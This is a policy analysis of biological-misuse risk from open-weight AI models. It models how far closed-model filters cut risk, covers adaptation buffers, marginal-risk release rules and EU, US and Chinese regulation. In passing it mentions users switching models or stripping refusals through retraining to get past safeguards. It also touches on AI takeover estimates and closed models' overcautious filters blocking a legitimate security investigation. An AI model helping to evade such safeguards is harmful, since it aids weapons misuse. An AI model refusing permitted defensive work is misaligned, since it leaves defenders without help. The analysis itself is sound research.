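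The table shows the share of added risk removed for other values of *s* and *r*, with *e* still at 90%. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured any of them for real biological misuse.

| Blocked users who switch | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 68% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 72% | 54% | 25% | 18% |
| 100% | 68% | 45% | 9% | 0% |

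Once open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones, better filters on closed models reduce risk only slightly further. If 80% of blocked users switch and *r* is 0.9, a filter that blocks 99% of misuse instead of 90% raises the share of risk removed from 25% to 28%. With the 90% filter, halving the open-weight model's uplift, perhaps by filtering hazardous material out of its training data, would raise the share from 25% to 58%.

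The value of *r* depends on the task. An open-weight model that trails the leading model on every benchmark can still have an *r* near 1 for a task that both models handle well, and one that matches the leading model on most benchmarks can have an *r* near 0 for a task only the leading model can do. A capability lag in months therefore can't be converted directly into a value of *r*.

The lag affects how long safeguards work well. Suppose that, for one dangerous ability, *r* is 0 until an open-weight model matches the leading one and 1 afterwards. With the other inputs unchanged, the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk before the match and 18% after it. Over the first year, they remove an average of 42% if the lag is four months and 66% if it is eight months.

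### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out detection and deterrence. A company that notices misuse can ban the user or alert the authorities, and the fear of being caught may deter others. If detection stopped a quarter of the people who would otherwise switch, *s* would fall from 80% to 60%. The share of risk removed at an *r* of 0.9 would then rise from 25% to 41%. But detecting misuse doesn't always stop it, as the covert platform's quick return to Claude showed.

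The formula also treats all blocked users as equally dangerous. Skilled people are more likely to get past a filter and to know where else to look, so a filter may mainly stop those who were least likely to succeed. In that case, blocking 90% of misuse would remove much less than 90% of the risk, even if nobody switched to another model.

The calculation leaves out people who start with an open-weight model. If their number grows each year, the total risk can rise even while safeguards on closed models keep removing the same share of the risk from those models.

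A percentage also doesn't measure the size of the risk. Removing 25% of the risk from a very capable model could save more lives than removing 72% of the risk from a weak one. But if the risk stays the same and the share removed falls, the filters give less protection while hindering legitimate biologists just as much. A developer would then have good reason to loosen its filters on topics where open-weight models already give equally good help.

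### The adaptation buffer

Even temporary protection is valuable if governments and companies use the time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet.

Toner notes that training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper. She writes that a task may need a world-class computing cluster at first and run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can track the frontier by focusing on a few enormous computing projects. But to prevent biological misuse, it would have to control access to a fixed level of ability, which more people and machines can reach every year.

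She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also compares AI to nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but they were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

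Toner concludes that trying indefinitely to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would be ineffective and would damage freedom. She also criticises supporters of open models who stop the argument there, because the danger remains. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want society to put more effort into reducing the harm from abilities that do spread.

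For biology, Toner suggests several ways to use the buffer:

- screening access to key materials and services, such as synthetic DNA
- developing vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens, and the capacity to produce them quickly
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding the systems that detect and monitor outbreaks

She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch, but they show why a lag of three to eight months is short. In that time, a government might buy protective equipment or tighten existing screening rules, but it could hardly develop a new kind of vaccine or build the factories to make it.

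The buffer can be longer than the lag, because it begins when people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it:

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

If testers foresee an ability a year before the first model reaches it, and open-weight models follow four months later, defenders have 16 months to prepare. Toner wants to lengthen that period. Uplift trials and better forecasts can help testers foresee abilities earlier, and limited delays to open releases can give defenders more time. She therefore values keeping the newest models private, although she opposes permanent restrictions.

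Some people have told Toner that the frontier is what matters, because defenders can use the leading models against attackers who have older ones. She thinks this can work to some extent, but only as one part of using the buffer. In biology, a better model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test and manufacture it.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or the necessary defences could prove too hard to build. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable. Defenders would then have almost no warning, and nobody could withdraw the models.

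### The buffer that opened in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices make biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, published a week later, Adler (2025) took this as a warning that an openly available model with the same ability would soon follow.

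Adler, who had led the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, noted that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 only four months after OpenAI previewed it. He saw no secret technique behind Opus 4 that would hold competitors back for long. Anthropic's leaders had also said publicly that DeepSeek's model had few if any guardrails on sensitive biological questions, though it was not yet highly capable in biology. Adler feared a model that combined DeepSeek's openness with Opus 4's ability.

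With a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model would have matched Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026. By December 2026, 19 months had passed since Opus 4's release. Even if open-weight models catch up in biology at half the usual speed, the buffer for this level of ability is probably gone, though the missing biology tests leave some doubt.

It is less clear how dangerous that level of ability was. Opus 4 was among the models that later gave novices little or no measurable help in the largest laboratory trial. Adler accepted that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, because few people want to cause mass harm and laboratory materials might be harder to get than expected. But he didn't think it was safe to rely on either possibility.

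Each ability has its own buffer. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its best models were still below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. The buffer for this ability has arguably begun, because developers already test for the ability, but it has not ended. When a leading model reaches CB-2, its safeguards could be very effective for a few months, because no open-weight model will offer the same help during that time.

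The buffer for a given ability ends once an attacker can download a model that has the ability, will use it on request and runs on equipment the attacker can get. After that, safeguards on closed models may still deter some people, but they no longer give defenders time to prepare. DNA screening and vaccine development remain worthwhile, but defenders have to work on them while the threat already exists.

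### Marginal risk and the falling bar

Before each release, open-weight developers face the related question of how much marginal risk it would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out a framework for assessing this risk that accounts for existing defences and how they are likely to improve in response. A developer can compare an open release with the present situation, or with a more restricted release of the same model through an API. Under the framework, the developer should not assume that the restricted release is safe, because API safeguards can fail too.

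The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports considering marginal risk because doing so keeps restrictions in proportion to the danger. But it warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases in risk add up. Suppose a government would never accept a model that raises a novice's chance of success by 20 percentage points, but each developer checks only that its own model adds no more than five points to the best model already available. After four releases that all pass this check, the public could have a model that raises the novice's chance by 20 points.

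One careless release can do the same thing at once. If a company publishes a 15-point model without testing it, every later model up to that level appears to add no risk. Withdrawing that model would not restore the old baseline. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after the original disappeared from its official page.

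Experts draw opposite conclusions from the permanence of open-weight releases. Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because the company could do little after publishing the weights. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that permanence makes marginal risk a poor guide for open-weight models. It accepts comparisons with other models as one kind of evidence, but calls it a "slippery slope" to make each open release depend on a comparison with the last one.

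The second view is more convincing as a rule for a whole industry. Marginal risk is a useful measure of what one release would change, but it doesn't show whether the total risk has become too high. A developer therefore also needs a limit that doesn't move when a competitor releases a new model.

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two. They accept that a model adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. But they also want developers to use fixed red lines, review whether the cumulative trend justifies changing the threshold, and test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by retraining it. Their thresholds also depend on how well society can cope, so a model might be acceptable only where DNA suppliers screen their orders.

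### DeepSeek's L1 rule

DeepSeek's L1 level has a moving baseline of this kind, because it exempts any model weaker than the strongest open-weight one from red-line analysis.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a biology test and a new DeepSeek model scores 60, which puts it at L2. Another company then publishes a model that scores 70, without testing it for biological risk. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis. The public now has two models that nobody has compared with a red line, and both are more capable than the original baseline model.

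刘 reports that DeepSeek can still stop a release whose risk is unacceptable. But DeepSeek defines unacceptable risk by its red lines, so it is unclear how an ordinary assessment would identify such a risk at L1.

DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model protects nobody if a stronger one is already available. An attacker will choose the most useful model, so releasing a weaker one changes nothing. Withholding the weaker model would deprive scientists and businesses of a useful tool and leave them more dependent on a single competitor.

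This argument holds if the new model is worse than the stronger one for every harmful purpose, but a lower score doesn't guarantee that. The new model might be better at one important task, refuse less often, or be small enough to run on an ordinary computer, in which case it could reach many more people despite being slightly less capable. The argument also weakens the case for releasing the new model, because scientists and businesses can use the stronger one too.

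The rule also gives developers less reason to object to a competitor's careless release, because that release can let them publish their own models with fewer checks. DeepSeek could avoid this by requiring a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level of biological ability, whatever its rivals have released. It could still conclude that a release adds little risk, but it would have to assess the total risk first.

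### Greenblatt's case for accepting the cost

Soon after Anthropic released Opus 4, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that the benefits of releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons probably outweigh the harm. He holds this view even though he estimates that such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards have this ability.

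An expected number of deaths is an average over a small chance of a catastrophe and a large chance that nothing happens. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The figure would reach 100,000 if the increase were about 0.33 points, or if some of the pandemics were deadlier than COVID-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and says that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

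He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so he would consider the releases harmful on these grounds alone.

Greenblatt changes his answer because he is more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover is roughly 30%, and that the expected death toll from AI might be 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain models and study their internal workings, which could help them make later systems safer. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

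With numbers this large, even a tiny benefit can outweigh the harm. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, or 16,000 times Greenblatt's estimate of one year's deaths from biological misuse. Open weights would offset those deaths if they reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000, but would double the harm if they increased it by the same amount. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could increase the risk in some ways, such as by helping outsiders build more capable AI. His conclusion therefore depends on whether the overall effect is slightly positive or slightly negative, and nobody can currently measure an effect that small.

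He does not campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood", and he would consider one an aggressive step for a company to take alone. But he thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover should not campaign against them either. He still wants companies to test for biological risk, keep their existing promises and filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk from amateurs.

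One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release the weights of only their small models and still keep most of the research benefit. Small models take longer to become dangerous, and filtering their training data costs less. Another reader expected researchers to use larger models over time. Greenblatt says the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

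On the harms, one reader thought the 0.1% figure was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have simpler ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are few, but said his estimate requires only a small number of slightly competent attempts.

Other respondents questioned whether the two risks are separate. A wave of biological attacks could leave governments less able to make good decisions about AI at a critical time. Open weights could also give a country such as North Korea a nearly state-of-the-art model that it couldn't have built itself. Either effect would add to the larger risk that Greenblatt hopes open weights will reduce.

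His estimate also assumes that no comparable open-weight model exists yet. Once one does, another release at the same level adds much less harm and benefit. By the end of 2026, his argument therefore matters most for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. In biology, the next such ability is help with developing new weapons, and Greenblatt thinks open releases would probably do more harm than good once models can provide it.

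## Laws, agreements and proposals that reach open-weight developers

Only a government can impose safeguards on a developer that has made no promises. By the end of 2026, the European Union, several American states and China had rules for powerful AI models. The rules differ in which open-weight developers they cover and whether they mention biological weapons.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models that companies offer in the European Union, wherever they are based. If a developer publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, the Act exempts it from some of the paperwork required for closed models, such as detailed technical documentation.

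This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The European Commission can also add smaller models to the category. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. One example of systemic risk in the Act's introductory text is help with chemical and biological weapons.

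The EU's threshold is low enough to reach some Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. These duties usually don't apply to people who alter a released model. The Commission's guidelines treat them as the developer of a new model only if their changes take more than about a third of the computation used to train the original, and weakening a model's refusals takes far less.

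In July 2025, independent experts gave the Commission a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers assess every systemic-risk model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers almost the same four and also calls them systemic risks, so the company may have written it partly with European law in mind.

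CFG reports that, because downloaded models are hard to monitor, the code also encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the Commission's first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The code probably requires the most change from Mistral, which had published no safety framework by the end of 2025 and must now write one for any model with systemic risk.

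Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter much less to a foreign company that gives its weights away and earns little in Europe than to a company that sells its services there. A withdrawal order could remove a model from European websites, but not from the computers of people who already have it.

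A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU in its licence, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. Such a clause doesn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the files. In a similar example from CFG, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese users allegedly adapted them for military purposes anyway.

### American state laws and the White House accord

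California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

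The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state cannot block a release on the grounds that they are inadequate.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and it treats marginal risk more strictly than DeepSeek's policy does. Under SB 53, a developer may disregard dangerous information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source isn't an AI model. A competitor's careless release therefore doesn't weaken the standard in California, though it can under DeepSeek's L1 rule.

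The size limit matters more in practice. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimates, and the largest had used about a fifth that many. SB 53 therefore did not cover any of them.

New York's RAISE Act has similar thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The duties in Illinois's SB 315 also apply only to developers above a certain size.

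Computation thresholds are easy to apply, but they work better for leading developers than for later ones. Later developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so a model that is just as dangerous may fall below the threshold. Revenue thresholds have a similar weakness, because a company that gives away its best models can have many users and little income.

Federal law does not fill these gaps. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that the United States has no comprehensive system for requiring pre-release review, outside audits or incident reports, or for stopping a model's deployment.

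The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the six companies that signed it with President Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

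Anthropic and OpenAI already had detailed biological safeguards, so an outside audit could reveal more about Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose commitments on biology are thinner. However, none of the reported measures sets a biological threshold or covers the release of weights, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed it.

### China's rules at home and on exports

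China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, whether they run on open or closed models. According to CFG, the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. They don't cover someone abroad who downloads a model's weights and runs the model privately.

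China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for biological and other weapons. But the framework is guidance that developers are not legally required to follow.

In October 2026, China proposed rules on exporting the models themselves. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 in AI and five in biomedicine. The ministry took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way.

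ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety or similar measures.

Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 met the second condition, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none that large, though ChinaTalk expects their next models to be. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

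These conditions are poor indicators of biological danger, which depends heavily on the training data. Under the third condition, a model could need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. The conditions make more sense as a way to protect valuable technology, which ChinaTalk considers the main purpose of the controls on frontier models.

Open-weight releases would also face few restrictions. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and a company publishing a new model's weights could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would usually be granted as soon as the company files. IT之家, which reprinted the ministry's answers to reporters, adds that foreign customers could keep using restricted models through a website or API without a licence.

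The rules are therefore unlikely to stop an open release on safety grounds, but they give Beijing a record of who is publishing what and a procedure it could tighten later. ChinaTalk also says companies have an incentive to rush out their largest models before the final rules take effect, which would leave less time for safety tests.

The first approvals came within six days of the notice. On 22 October, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports this but mentions no safety test, biological or otherwise. The account was trying to reassure the industry, so its post shows that approval can be fast but doesn't show how closely officials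 examined the models.

### Where biology appears

China's draft export controls address pathogens and AI separately. The ministry proposes to ban exports of certain technologies involving disease-causing microbes, citing public health and national biosecurity. Its explanation of the AI controls is about malicious code. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson warning that non-state actors could use such technology to attack infrastructure and government systems. A model that helped those actors with a pathogen would raise a similar concern, but the ministry didn't mention this.

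| Rule | Who must follow it | Biological risk | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of systemic-risk models offered in the EU, including foreign ones | An example of systemic risk | Covered if the model has systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Covered |
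| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Covered |
| White House accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | No specific measure reported | No specific measure reported |
| China's 2023 measures | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Not a focus | Covered only as part of such a service |
| China's draft export controls | Exporters of the listed Chinese technologies | Pathogen technology, listed separately from AI | Automatic licence for new releases; public technology exempt |

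EU and American state laws address AI and biological weapons most directly, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose binding rules address the subject less directly. Of the laws in the table, only the EU AI Act both mentions the risk of biological weapons and clearly covers some Chinese open-weight models.

Talks between the United States and China could in principle narrow this gap. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel helps mainly after something has gone wrong. The announcement did not include shared biological tests or a common limit on releasing weights.

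Goldsmith (2026), in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, argues that the two countries share an interest in reducing these risks because an outbreak would spread beyond the country where it began. Existing treaties offer little help. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans such weapons but has no system for verifying compliance, and its members designed it for state programmes, not individuals with a downloaded model. Goldsmith wants the United States to watch for groups building harmful biological models and to share what it learns, even with rivals such as China. Such monitoring might detect a group that collaborates online, but it would miss someone who works alone.

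### The dispute over restricting release

The United States had already tried to restrict foreign access to American closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

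Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls this the first US export control on an AI model. The government imposed it because of a possible weakness in the models' protections against cyberattacks, not because of biological risk. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own machines. A government cannot have GLM-5.2 switched off overnight, as it can with a hosted model.

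By July, the US and Chinese governments had both signalled that they would rein in open-weight models, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was considering whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology, and whether to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

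More than 70 companies responded that month with their letter against a ban. Lawfare counts over 230 signatories in addition to Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, perhaps because more organisations signed later. According to CBS News, the companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and make weaknesses easier to find and fix.

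Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Evo 2's public weights let outside researchers measure how well its data filtering worked, which is some evidence for the companies' side. But an attacker can study a public model's safeguards just as closely, so open weights may help researchers learn a good deal about safeguards while making that model's safeguards easier to defeat.

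The breach at Hugging Face became the standard example of why defenders need open models. When closed models blocked part of its investigation, the company used a Chinese open-weight model, according to *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026).

The episode is good evidence that filters on closed models can obstruct defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that everyone needs the weights, since a closed model with fewer restrictions for trusted users might have been enough. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer such access for defensive research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Biologists who work with pathogens could face the same problem.

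Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could keep comparable models from malicious users in other countries. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the greater danger is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. These objections are strong against a general ban on open weights but weaker against a rule for the few models that give substantial help with biological weapons, because most users would lose nothing under such a rule.

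Both sides also have money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the AI companies' safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and restrictions on open models would protect the two companies. Nvidia, meanwhile, sells chips to the people who run those models. These interests don't justify dismissing either side's arguments, but they are a reason to rely on independent tests.

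In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes making safer American open-weight models a national priority, to compete with Chinese models instead of banning them. If the American models were good enough, businesses and scientists might choose them, and more of the world's software would run on models trained on carefully filtered data. An attacker could still pick the most permissive model available, so this would do more to make ordinary use safer than to prevent deliberate misuse.

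### Release in stages after outside testing

CFG proposes making openness depend on evidence of safety. A developer would publish weights only when credible evidence showed that it could manage the risks, and a more capable model would need stronger evidence. One way to do this is to widen access step by step:

1. Outside testers receive the weights privately, measure the model's biological ability and retrain it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
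2. The developer offers the model through its own service, with filters and monitoring.
3. Vetted researchers get the weights under an agreement to keep them secure.
4. The developer publishes the weights if the earlier steps have revealed no unacceptable risk.

In a staged release, the developer can stop at any step before the last, which could keep a dangerous model from becoming public. A delay of a few months would also add to the adaptation buffer. Staged release would not help with models that are already available, or with abilities that people discover only after the final step. It would also depend on good biological tests, which few outsiders have run on open-weight models.

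Staged release depends on the developer's goodwill unless a law requires it. The Belfer Center suggests that the US government set safety goals and license private auditors to check whether developers meet them. Government bodies such as CAISI would provide the technical standards. Private auditors could examine more models than a small public agency can. But developers who choose and pay their own auditors may favour lenient ones, so the government would need to check the auditors' work and be able to revoke their licences.

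An American law of this kind could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. If they do, requiring a licence before publication could be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start. A narrow rule with a published biological threshold, a short deadline for the decision and a right of appeal would probably be more likely to survive a challenge than one that gives broad discretion to refuse a release.

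Such a law would not bind a company that publishes its weights in China. The Belfer Center hopes to extend the system through treaties, which would take years. China could act sooner, because it already plans to make companies register their largest releases. ChinaTalk reports that companies would enter the recipient, the technology and its intended use on the registration form. Adding the results of an independent biological test to the form would make registration a safety check, though only for models that meet the export conditions.

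### Duties on platforms that host or serve models

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at certain chokepoints. Hosting platforms are one possible chokepoint, because people still need a way to access a model even when it is free to copy. Some platforms, such as Hugging Face, store model files for people to download. Others run the model on their own computers and sell access to it.

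A law could require download sites to ask for biological test results before listing a highly capable model, and to remove altered versions advertised as free of safeguards. This would make such models harder to find, which might deter casual users. It would not remove copies that people already have, and determined users could get the files from foreign sites or from one another.

Companies that host the models could do more, because they can filter and monitor requests, and a large share of ordinary use passes through them. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai's models are available through Amazon Web Services. Duties on American hosts would therefore cover many users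 of Chinese models without the Chinese developers' cooperation.

These duties would work best for the largest models, because a user blocked by a filter can download a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Screening synthetic DNA orders would still be a barrier, because it works regardless of which model gave the advice.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an AI agent has permission to do. Hosts control much of that system when they run agents for customers, so a law could also require them to limit an agent's access to biological design tools. But heavy penalties might lead hosts to block too much, and researchers who had moved to open-weight models to avoid overcautious filters would then face them again.

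The reported American plan to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models depends on a model's country of origin, so it would cover harmless Chinese models and miss dangerous American or European ones. It could also push users towards foreign hosts, over which the United States has less influence. A duty based on measured biological ability would avoid the first problem and, by affecting fewer models, reduce the second.

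### Government testing of foreign models

CAISI and UK AISI already test Chinese models once the weights are public. They could add private biological tests and retrain the models for misuse to see what a skilled attacker might get from them.

Even after a model's release, hosts can use test results to decide which models need stricter treatment, health agencies can use them to judge how much time they have to prepare, and other developers may find reason to hold back a similar model. To influence the release itself, testers would need the weights beforehand, and a Chinese developer might hesitate to give its newest model to a foreign government. A Chinese institute could run the same tests instead, if both governments agreed on what to measure.

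Testing could also set the conditions for stronger action. The Counterfactual proposes several levels of American intervention on open-weight models, nearly all of which would apply only if the government concluded, for example after standardised tests, that the models posed an unacceptable risk. This would avoid restricting useful models on suspicion alone. The choice of threshold would be politically important, because a finding against a Chinese model could lead to trade restrictions. The government would have to publish enough about its method to show that it held American models to the same standard, while keeping the test questions private so that developers could not train on them and attackers could not learn from them.
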